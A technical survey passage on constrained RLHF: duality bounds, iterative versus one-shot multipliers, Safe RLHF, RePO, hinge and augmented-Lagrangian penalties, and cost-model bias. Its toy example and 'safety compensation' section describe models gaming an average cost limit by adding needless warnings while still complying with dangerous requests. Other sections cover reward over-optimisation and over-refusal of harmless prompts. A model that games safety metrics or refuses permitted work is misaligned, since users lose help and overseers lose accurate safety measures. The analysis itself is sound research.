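The network's dual function is therefore at most δ below the unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues deduce that the network's dual value is within order ν of the constrained optimum in distribution space. With M = 1, λ = 1, β = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, δ is 0.021.

The bound on the constraint is much weaker. If training finds the best policy the network can represent at λ⋆, that policy's Lagrangian value is within 0.021 of the unrestricted maximum, so its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most 0.021/0.1 = 0.21. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability it gives to any set of responses differs from the optimal policy's by at most √(0.21/2), or about 0.32. For costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost could therefore be as high as 0.52 when the limit is 0.2.

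Zhang and colleagues obtain the same number by another route. Their theorem for the one-shot method bounds the constraint error by

√(2L(M + β + Mλ⋆)ν),

where L is the largest curvature of the dual function. With L = 2.5, this is √0.105, again 0.32. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a ν of about 0.00001. The square root has the same origin as in the supervised-learning theorem of Elenter and colleagues, with the KL penalty now supplying the curvature that their theorem had to assume.

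The error in the penalised reward is at most λ⋆ times the constraint error plus δ, which is about 0.35 here. The printed theorem omits the factor λ⋆, although the proof includes it.

A violation this large can occur even when the shortfall is small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, a policy that gives response A 49% of the time has a Lagrangian value only 0.021 below the maximum at λ⋆. But if a network can closely imitate the optimal policy, its shortfall is usually much smaller than δ, because the Lagrangian is flat near its peak. For example, raising the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.205 lowers the Lagrangian by about 0.000008.

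This flatness helps less when there are many possible responses. Suppose a network can't avoid giving 0.5% of its probability to responses that the optimal policy gives with probability one in a billion. Its KL divergence from the optimal policy is then at least 0.07, and with β = 0.1 the shortfall is at least 0.007, almost a thousand times larger than in the example.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that trains in several rounds and adjusts the multiplier between them. It searches for the multiplier that is optimal for the network, which may differ from λ⋆, and this adds a second source of error. The bound becomes

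2√((L + L²/μ)(M + β + Mλ)ν),

where μ is the curvature of the unrestricted dual function at λ⋆ and λ is now the network's optimal multiplier. Since μ can't exceed L, this is at least twice the one-shot bound if the two multipliers are similar. With the curvature of 1.6 from the two-response example, it is 0.73.

In an appendix, they allow for noisy estimates and imperfect training, and bound the best dual value much as Paternain and colleagues did. However, the resulting theorem about reward and constraint errors applies to the network's exact Lagrangian maximiser at the best multiplier, and training doesn't produce that policy. The proof also assumes unbiased gradient estimates, but estimates from an imperfectly trained model are generally biased because they measure that model's safety instead of the exact maximiser's.

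### How errors add up over a long response

All of these bounds depend on ν, and a small error per token can make ν large. Suppose a policy always gives one particular 500-token response, and the network can give each correct token a probability of at most 99.9%. At best, the network then produces the whole response with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The remaining 0.39 goes to other responses, so the absolute differences between the policy's and the network's response probabilities add up to about 0.79.

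With ν = 0.79 and the other numbers unchanged, δ is about 1.65, which is more than the whole range of rewards from 0 to 1. To keep ν at 0.01, the network's error per token would have to be at most about 0.00001. Treating a response as a single action removed the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the 2019 bound of Paternain and colleagues, but the bound still depends on the length of the task through ν.

Zhang and colleagues defend a small ν by pointing out that large transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, and that developers keep fine-tuned models close to the reference model. Neither argument fully supports the assumption. Their experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small, rank-8 correction to them. Staying close to the reference model helps only with policies near it, while the assumption covers every policy.

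The one-shot bound needs a weaker assumption, because its proof requires the network to approximate only the optimal policy. This is far more plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't measure how well their network approximates that policy.

The scale of the scores weakens the bound further, since M is at least 20 in the experiments. With λ = 1, ν = 0.01, and a curvature of 7.4 from Huang and colleagues' predictions, the one-shot theorem allows a safety error of about 2.4 points. The margins in the experiments were between 3 and 9.

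### One round of training or several

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, with the same reward and cost models as Huang and colleagues. The iterative method starts from the multiplier that the one-shot method uses. In each of four rounds, it generates 64 responses to each of 600 prompts with the current model, measures their average safety, adjusts the multiplier and trains for one pass through the data. The one-shot method trains for four passes with a fixed multiplier, so both do the same amount of training. Generating and scoring the extra responses adds about two and a half hours per model.

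The table shows how much each model improved on the reference model on test prompts:

| Required safety margin | Safety, one-shot | Safety, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
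| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The iterative results for margins 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, including their confidence intervals, so one of them may be a copying error. If we leave out margin 4, the iterative method met all six remaining margins and the one-shot method met two. The iterative method was 0.8 from the required margin on average, and the one-shot method was 1.4 from it. The one-shot method came closer only at margin 9, where the iterative method overshot by 2.4.

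The method with the tighter bound therefore did worse. This is consistent with the theorems, which give upper limits on the error and assume that training finds the network's exact Lagrangian maximiser. The iterative method measures the safety of the model it has trained and corrects the multiplier accordingly, whatever caused the error, while the one-shot method makes no such correction.

A poorly chosen multiplier can't fully explain why the one-shot models did worse. Changing the multiplier trades helpfulness for safety, but the iterative model was better on both in five of the six comparisons. The one-shot models must have ended further from the best penalised reward, unless the iterative models had much larger KL divergences. At margin 9, with β = 0.1, the iterative model's divergence would have to be at least 26 higher to cancel its advantage in helpfulness. The paper doesn't report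 these divergences.

The one-shot method also did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues predicted an improvement of 2.82 for one model and measured between 2.49 and 3.07, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.35 for a margin of 3. Both groups used the same reference model and scoring models, but different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. Training details that the theory leaves out may therefore matter more than the difference between the two bounds.

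Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the models' responses, as a check that doesn't rely on the cost model used in training. It usually rated the iterative models higher on both helpfulness and safety. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts, it rated them safer at every margin.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the iterative method to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, with one constraint on harmlessness and one on humour. They describe the constraints as generally satisfied. By their reported averages, the model met both margins in 7 of 14 settings and missed by less than 0.04 in another 4. The largest miss was in humour, which improved by 0.94 when the margin was 1.2. As the margins tightened, the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 to slightly below zero. They didn't run the one-shot method on this task, so it is unclear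 whether the advantage of several rounds carries over to two constraints.

### Primal-dual DPO

The methods above need a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the number of trained models from three to two by solving the closed-form policy formula for the reward.

Ordinary DPO needs pairs labelled by the quantity it should maximise. Here that quantity is r − λc, but annotators label helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Du and colleagues first train a model π_r with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels alone. The closed form then expresses the reward through π_r, and the penalised reward through π_λ. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in cost between two responses y and y′ to the same prompt:

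c(y) − c(y′) = (β/λ) × [log(π_r(y)/π_λ(y)) − log(π_r(y′)/π_λ(y′))].

The factors Z cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. A response counts as more harmful the lower its probability under the constrained model relative to the purely helpful model. Training adjusts the constrained model until the right-hand side predicts which response annotators judged more harmful. The formula does not hold at λ = 0, where the solution is π_r.

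After each round, the algorithm updates the multiplier using human judgements of whether new responses are safe. Du and colleagues prove that a policy drawn at random from all K rounds loses reward and violates the constraint by amounts of order 1/√K, plus errors from estimating the cost and from gaps in the preference data. They point out that the reward guarantee of Huang and colleagues assumes that the optimal policy is feasible under the learned cost model, which is hard to verify and which their own theorem doesn't need to assume.

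However, its error terms are impractically large because they grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵² different responses of 500 tokens, so no realistic amount of preference data could make the bound informative. A second version of the algorithm collects new preference data during training and steers towards responses that the existing data cover poorly. Its bound no longer depends on the original data's coverage, but it still depends on the number of possible pairs.

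The algorithm they tested also differs from the one in the theorem, because repeated human feedback would be expensive. One version fixes the multiplier λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ using an existing cost model, adding less than an hour of training.

Du and colleagues compared both versions with other open models based on Alpaca-7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both had better reward and cost scores than all the other methods. On the Safe RLHF test set, the adaptive version improved considerably on the model it started from, but a model trained with Safe RLHF still did better. Training that model required more memory because it uses separate reward and cost models.

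The convergence theorem assumes that the policy in each round can be any policy of the closed form whose reward and cost functions stay within fixed bounds. This amounts to optimizing directly over distributions, where the problem is concave. Du and colleagues leave open the extension to parametrized policies, because the constrained problem can then be non-convex.

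## What an average safety constraint delivers in language models

A fine-tuned language model can meet its cost limit exactly and still give harmful answers to some prompts, because the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts. Much of the work on constrained fine-tuning builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that used the average as a practical substitute for a stricter requirement.

### Safe RLHF

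In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

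The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If C is the cost score of a response, the labels train

σ(C) = 1/(1 + exp(−C))

to be the probability that the response is harmful. A score of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and harmful, at a probability of 50%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They meant this limit to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely. If the lowest possible cost is −20, an average of −3 rules out only harm rates above 85%, since 85% of responses could have costs just above zero while the rest had costs of −20.

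Training uses PPO-Lagrangian with a modified multiplier update,

ln λ ← ln λ + αλv,

where α is a step size and v is the current violation, which they estimate from a moving average of the cost. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and a steady violation of 5, λ takes about 46 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1. The ordinary update would take 5.

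The policy maximises the penalised reward divided by 1 + λ, and Dai and colleagues charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. Before the division, the policy's objective is therefore

r − λc − (β/2)(1 + λ) × KL.

A higher multiplier also pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference model. If training converges, the effective KL weight is β(1 + λ)/2, which equals the nominal β only when λ is 1.

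Training started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. In each round, the researchers collected new responses and annotations, trained new reward and cost models of the same size, and fine-tuned the language model again. Before the second and third rounds, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training data.

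According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings, which turn pairwise preferences into a single scale, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness with human judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, they rose by 245 and 268. By the usual Elo formula, the human ratings mean the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains can't all be due to the multiplier, because the training prompts and scoring models also changed between rounds.

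### Fixed weights in fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4 evaluations, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

With a KL penalty, some fixed weight always gives the constrained optimum in distribution space, so the disadvantage of fixed weights must come from training or from a coarse choice of weights. No run used a weight between 2 and 5. The formula for the fixed-weight reward also omits the division by 1 + λ, so a weight of 100 would make the KL penalty very weak relative to the scores.

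*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) made a cleaner comparison on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The adaptive multiplier on harm rose to 2.0 and then settled at about 1.4, and the trained model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of adversarial test prompts. Fixing the multiplier at 2 gave 8.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as training without a limit. The value at which a multiplier settles may thus be a poor fixed weight, although this comparison used only one random seed.

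### What came after Safe RLHF

Alpaca-7B was built on the first LLaMA model, which Llama 2 had already replaced by the time Dai and colleagues published their paper. Later work changed the training method more than the basic problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which uses high-confidence tests; SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training; and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. One-shot and iterative dualization keep the average constraint but find the multiplier differently.

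### Ninety ordinary prompts and ten dangerous ones

Suppose that out of every 100 prompts, 90 are ordinary and 10 ask for something dangerous. The model can answer each kind in two ways:

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain | 5 | −5 |
| Ordinary | With unnecessary warnings | 4.9 | −6 |
| Dangerous | Complies | 10 | 5 |
| Dangerous | Refuses | 0 | −5 |

If the model answers the ordinary prompts plainly and complies with every dangerous request, its average cost is

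(90 × (−5) + 10 × 5)/100 = −4.

This is well below a limit of 0, even though a tenth of the answers are harmful.

Tightening the limit to −4.9 requires the model to reduce its total cost by 90 points. It could do this by refusing nine of the dangerous requests, which would lose 90 points of reward, or by adding warnings to all the ordinary answers, which would lose only 9. The best policy therefore adds the warnings and still complies with every dangerous request. The duality gap is zero, and this policy is the only Lagrangian maximiser at a multiplier of 0.5, so solving the problem more accurately would not change the result. The model starts to refuse only when the limit is below −4.9, and it refuses all ten requests only at a limit of −5.9.

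The warnings hardly make the answers safer. Lowering a score from −5 to −6 reduces the estimated probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.2%, but it counts as much in the average as any other one-point reduction. If harmful answers scored 1 and all others 0, very safe answers couldn't offset harmful ones. A limit of 1% would then force the model to refuse nine of the ten dangerous requests. It could still comply with the tenth, and all the harm the limit permits could fall on a single topic.

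*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "safety compensation" and measures it in models trained with Safe RLHF. An Alpaca-7B model had an average cost of −12.50, yet 9.4% of its responses had a positive cost. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had an average cost of −6.92, and 23.3% of its responses had a positive cost.

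A model that only just meets its limit on average can still exceed it in many individual responses. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by alternating DPO with updates to the multiplier. The model they describe as optimal for a limit of 0 had an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses had a positive cost. This estimate is rough because actual scores tend to form separate safe and harmful clusters.

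### Penalising each harmful response

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost c with max(c, 0) before taking the average. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate responses and separate those with a positive cost from the rest.
2. Train on the safe responses to increase reward alone, and on the unsafe ones to increase reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
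3. Raise λ in proportion to the average of max(c, 0), up to a fixed cap.

In the 100-prompt example, unnecessary warnings no longer reduce the penalty, so the model leaves them out of ordinary answers. Complying with a dangerous request scores 10 − 5λ and refusing scores 0, so the model refuses once λ exceeds 2.

The penalty must rectify each cost before averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty on max(average cost, 0), which disappears once the average meets the limit. In the example, at a limit of 0, this penalty does not train the model to refuse anything.

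The average of max(c, 0) can't be negative, so the weight λ in RePO never falls and no policy satisfies the stricter constraint with slack. Slater's condition therefore fails, and Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality very likely fails too. However, with a KL penalty and a maximum response length, the duality gap is zero in distribution space if the reference model gives some probability to a safe response for every prompt. As λ grows, the Lagrangian maximiser moves its probability onto the safe responses, and its value approaches the constrained optimum. No finite multiplier is optimal, because at any finite λ each harmful response keeps a small part of its original probability.

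Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The change in reward is relative to the starting model:

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
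| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On both models, RePO produced less than half as many unsafe responses as Safe RLHF when measured by the cost model, and just over 40% fewer when measured by GPT-4, without lowering the reward. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used existing public releases of the Safe RLHF and SACPO models, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results. They trained all the Llama models themselves.

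They also started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't reduce the number of unsafe responses, but training with RePO did. This is the most direct evidence that the form of the constraint matters.

RePO still didn't make every response safe. The cost model used in training assigned a positive cost to between 4% and 8.5% of responses. GPT-4 rated 28% to 31% of responses unsafe, but mostly on different prompts, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the cost model's error. On Alpaca-7B, the safer baseline is Safe RLHF according to the cost model but SACPO according to GPT-4.

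### Stopping before a reward misleads

Constraints can also keep training from over-optimising a learned reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), over-optimisation occurs when training on an imperfect reward first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges and training a second one to imitate it.

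Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the turning point as a constraint in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic scores as the measure of true quality because human ratings were too expensive.

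Maximising either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The reward value at which quality peaks is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best values for them together differed from those found separately, and the joint values worked better as targets.

Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each average reward to equal its proxy point. The multiplier for an equality constraint can be negative, so training can push a reward down as well as up. This method and a similar one with minimum rewards achieved higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights were the best of ten trial settings. A third variant maximised the rewards but capped them at their proxy points. It did less well, which the researchers attribute to instability.

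Setting the targets 10% too low or too high reduced quality. Finding accurate targets required ten training runs and repeated measurements of the true objective. A search that adjusted the targets during training needed only one run, but in one example it settled on a local optimum. Moskovitz and colleagues note that their convergence guarantee covers only averages over training, and they suggest using ReLOAD to extend it to the final policy.

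Their implementation limits the multipliers with a smooth function that flattens out near its bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model based on a language model. It reports that this function makes the multipliers react too slowly, and replaces it with a simple cut-off at the same bounds.

A proxy point is the average reward at which quality peaks for one series of models. A policy that reaches the same average reward in another way may differ in quality, so the proxy point may be the wrong target for the constrained model even if training hits it exactly.

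### When the cost model is wrong

Dai and colleagues' cost models ranked pairs of responses the same way annotators did in 74–76% of test cases. The models classified individual responses as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Training can make the remaining errors more common because a harmful response with a low cost score is not penalized.

A cost model can also rank responses well and still get the average wrong. A small bias shifts the true harm rate away from the limit by the same amount. Han points out that a large bias can leave no policy able to bring the measured rate down to the limit, so the multiplier climbs to its maximum. A large bias can also put the measured rate below the limit when training starts, in which case the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

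Han limited both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests to 10%. A language model with 4 billion parameters scored the answers, and it estimated a refusal rate of 18% on harmless training prompts when the labelled rate was 2%. Meeting the limit by the model's estimates would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore rose to 2.8, which penalised refusals that hardly ever happened and worked against the limit on harm.

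To separate the effect of the average from that of the ranking, Han raised the probabilities from a more accurate scoring model to a power, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With a power of 0.3, all probabilities increased and both multipliers reached their maximum of 10. With a power of 3, all probabilities decreased, both multipliers ended at zero, and harm on the test prompts was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original probabilities. The effects on the multipliers were the same in all three runs.

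The remedy is to label some training responses and fit a curve that converts scores into rates. With 200 labels per question, the bias fell to about 0.01. Han uses the corrected scores to compute the penalty and update the multiplier, but keeps the original scores in the base reward, where small differences between responses help the policy learn. Averaged over three runs, the harm rate on 1,037 adversarial prompts was 8.9% without limits, 7.6% with uncorrected limits and 4.8% with corrected limits. Refusals on 100 harmless test prompts rose from 1.3% without limits to 4.0%.

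The correction depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from the same language model that judged the test responses. A human annotator who labelled 200 responses usually agreed with the model, but the model flagged only 72% of the responses the annotator considered harmful. Training with labels from a different language model gave similar results.

### A multiplier that never reaches the policy

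Han's policy uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the base reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of harm, so the penalised reward without the correction is

1 − (1 + λ)p.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the policy gets the same update whatever the multiplier is. In Han's runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without a limit.

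This does not affect the dual problem, but the policy step no longer responds to the multiplier. One remedy is to leave out the division. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead standardises the reward and the costs separately before weighting them. The multiplier cancels completely only if the reward on harmful prompts consists of the safety score alone. If responses also differed in helpfulness, the multiplier would still change which response scores highest, even after the division.

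### Prompts that differ from the training data

Whether a model meets an average constraint also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model always gives harmful answers to one kind of request and never to any other. If that kind makes up 1% of training prompts, the model meets a 1% limit on harm, but its harm rate rises to 10% if that kind makes up 10% of requests after release, even though neither the model nor the cost model has changed.

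Han tested a less artificial shift with HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful requests in images and were not used in training. In one corrected run, the harm rate over the last 20 training steps was 3.2%, below the 10% limit. On HADES, the corrected models averaged 12.8%, which exceeded the limit but was much lower than the 28.9% for models trained without limits and the 48.4% for the original model.

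Without any training, a system prompt that told the original model to decline harmful requests did about as well on HADES, with 12.4% harm. But it also made the model refuse 25% of the harmless test prompts. The corrected constraints therefore had a clear advantage in avoiding refusals of harmless prompts, but not in resisting unfamiliar attacks.

Per-response penalties such as RePO's have the same weakness, since they can penalise only responses that occur in training. Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, so longer conversations are a further shift from the training data. They name longer conversations as future work.

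### Evidence on larger models

Most experiments use small language models, and the largest one drops the multiplier:

| Work | Size of trained model | Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 70 million | Average cost | Adaptive |
| Han | 2 billion, with one test at 8 billion | Average rates of harm and refusal | Adaptive |
| Peng and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Every response | Only rises |
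| Dai and colleagues | 7 billion | Average cost | Adaptive |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | Average cost | Adaptive |
| Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend* | 70 billion | Every response | None |

The smallest experiment is one of the newest, and its reward model is about a hundred times larger than the model it trains. In Han's test at 8 billion parameters, the model already met the limit, so the test gives little evidence about whether an adaptive multiplier can make a model of that size safer. The corrected multiplier stayed inactive, while the uncorrected one raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

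Xu and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.0 70B for five tasks, including safety, mathematics and general conversation. Rules and language models checked whether each response met its requirements, such as giving the correct answer to a mathematics problem or not refusing a harmless request. Training then favoured responses that passed every check and had a high reward. They left out the multiplier because adjusting it alongside the policy takes extensive tuning. They also trained each task with its own reward model and settings, arguing that one set of weights may suit harmless prompts but lead to risky answers on dangerous ones.

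The method that constrains individual responses scored 7.4% higher than PPO on a test of general conversation and 12.5% higher on a test of harder questions. Its coding performance kept improving late in training, while PPO's fell sharply. These results are good evidence that constraints on individual responses can work at 70 billion parameters, but they aren't evidence about primal-dual training.

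All the experiments in the table with an adaptive multiplier use models with at most 8 billion parameters. None limits response length or tool use, and none covers the training of a deployed commercial model. They do not show whether the oscillation and bias seen in small models are better or worse at the scale of the leading systems.

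## Methods that rely less on strong duality

Training can enforce a limit without searching for the right weight on a linear penalty. Some methods change the shape of the penalty, some alternate between raising reward and cutting cost, and some leave the network unchanged and adjust its outputs. Most of them work even when the duality gap is positive, but they need something else, usually better optimisation or more accurate measurements.

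### Charging only for violations

The Lagrangian charges a policy for exceeding the limit and also pays it for unused allowance. A hinge penalty drops the payment:

R(π) − w max(0, C(π) − d).

In the two-response example, the objective with the hinge penalty is p − w max(0, p − 0.2). It has slope 1 up to p = 0.2 and slope 1 − w after that, so its maximum is at p = 0.2 for any w above 1. The linear Lagrangian never has its unique maximum at this policy. The hinge weight doesn't need precise tuning, since 1.5 and 15 give the same maximum.

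The threshold of 1 is the optimal multiplier λ⋆. When the gap is zero, every policy satisfies R(π) ≤ P⋆ + λ⋆(C(π) − d). A policy that breaks the limit therefore has a penalised score of at most P⋆ − (w − λ⋆)(C(π) − d), which is below P⋆ if w exceeds λ⋆. Optimisation textbooks call this kind of penalty exact, because a finite weight gives the constrained optimum.

A hinge penalty can give the exact constrained optimum even when the duality gap is positive, but its weight w must exceed the largest ratio of extra reward to violation among the policies that break the limit. In the problem with the sag, with reward 1 − cos x, cost sin x and a limit of 0.6, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, at x = π/2. Any w above 2 therefore gives the correct x, although no weight on a linear penalty does. In the plot of return against cost, the hinge replaces the straight line with one that is flat up to the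 limit and steep beyond it, so it can touch the curve inside the sag.

Training still has to find this maximum. In the same problem, x = π/2 remains a local maximum however large w is. With w = 3, gradient steps that start above x ≈ 1.25 end there, where the cost is 1. With the hinge, the duality gap no longer has to be zero, but training still requires good optimisation over a non-convex set of policies.

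It also gives up the benefit of mixing policies. If the two-response learner cannot randomise, it always gives response B for any w above 1.25 and earns 0, while a mixture of policies from primal-dual training earns 0.2.

### Certifiable safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies a hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 20 to a language model's average cost, so there is no multiplier to update. If a batch's average cost is over the limit, PPO adds the cost gradient with that weight. Otherwise, it trains only on reward and the usual regularisation.

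Its theorem covers policies that maximise the penalised objective. If rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and the penalty weight w is at least R_max/ε, such a policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the constrained optimum. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the constrained optimum has a non-negative return. If this fails, the weight must be twice as large. The theorem does not require strong duality or Slater's condition, but it does not show whether PPO finds the maximum.

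It also gives no useful limit on the violation in the experiments. The training settings clip scores at 50, so a weight of 20 allows a violation of up to 50/20 = 2.5, but the cost model's scores range from 0 to 1. The argument from the optimal multiplier is a better reason to expect a weight of 20 to work.

The paper prints the thresholds as −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost is between 0 and 1, so it can never be that low. With these values, the penalty would always be on and the method would reduce to an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. A reversed sign is more likely, since the paper elsewhere treats costs below 0.5 as safe.

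The paper offers a controlled comparison with Safe RLHF, changing the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators judged the responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
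| New | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The hinge helped with both cost models, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order. However, no run used a linear penalty with a weight of 20, so the improvement could come from the size of the weight rather than the hinge. The two rows with Safe RLHF's cost model may also underrate it. In the paper's test, that model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 58%. Dai and colleagues had measured about 85% or more, which suggests that the two groups used different data or applied the threshold differently.

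Dropping the multiplier update still leaves a weight to tune. With weights between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. With a weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. According to the paper, the right weight depends on the task.

Noise in the cost estimate helps explain why a hinge weight can be too large. Suppose that in the two-response example the gradients are exact, but the penalty switches on whenever a batch of 16 responses has an average cost above 0.2. The reward and penalty gradients then balance, on average, when a fraction 1/w of batches is over the limit. With w = 20, this happens at p ≈ 0.09, less than half the permitted rate.

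### Adding a quadratic term

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty of weight ρ. With v = C(π) − d for the violation, the policy maximises

R(π) − [max(0, λ + ρv)² − λ²] / (2ρ),

and the multiplier then becomes max(0, λ + ρv). Near the limit, the subtracted term equals λv + ρv²/2, the usual penalty plus a parabola.

In the two-response example, the maximiser is p = 0.2 + (1 − λ)/ρ when this lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 5 and λ = 0, the first round gives p = 0.4, and the multiplier rises to 1. The second round gives p = 0.2, and nothing changes after that. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian without the quadratic term has the same value for every p, and adding the term makes the right policy, p = 0.2, the only maximiser.

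The quadratic term can also close a duality gap. In the plot of return against cost, it replaces the straight line with an upward-opening parabola, which can reach into a sag in the curve. In the problem with the sag, the curve has a slope of 0.75 at the cost limit of 0.6. With λ = 0.75 and any ρ above 6.25, the parabola touches the curve only at the constrained optimum, and the gap of 0.4 disappears.

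Finding that multiplier may require a larger ρ. With ρ = 20 and λ starting at zero, exact maximisation gives costs of 0.642, 0.595 and 0.601 in the first three rounds. With ρ = 7, the costs are 1, about 0.23 and 1.

Instead of a zero duality gap, the method requires that some finite parabola fit above the curve at the constrained optimum and that the optimiser find the maximum. The effective weight on cost in each policy update is λ + ρv, so ρ acts like the proportional gain in PID control. A large ρ also amplifies noise in the measured cost and makes the objective steep in some directions and flat in others, which slows gradient methods.

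### A multiplier for every state

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea for limits that must hold from every starting state, not only on average. In its experiments, the discounted number of future unsafe steps had to stay below 0.1 from each state. A second network outputs the multipliers. Training repeats three steps:

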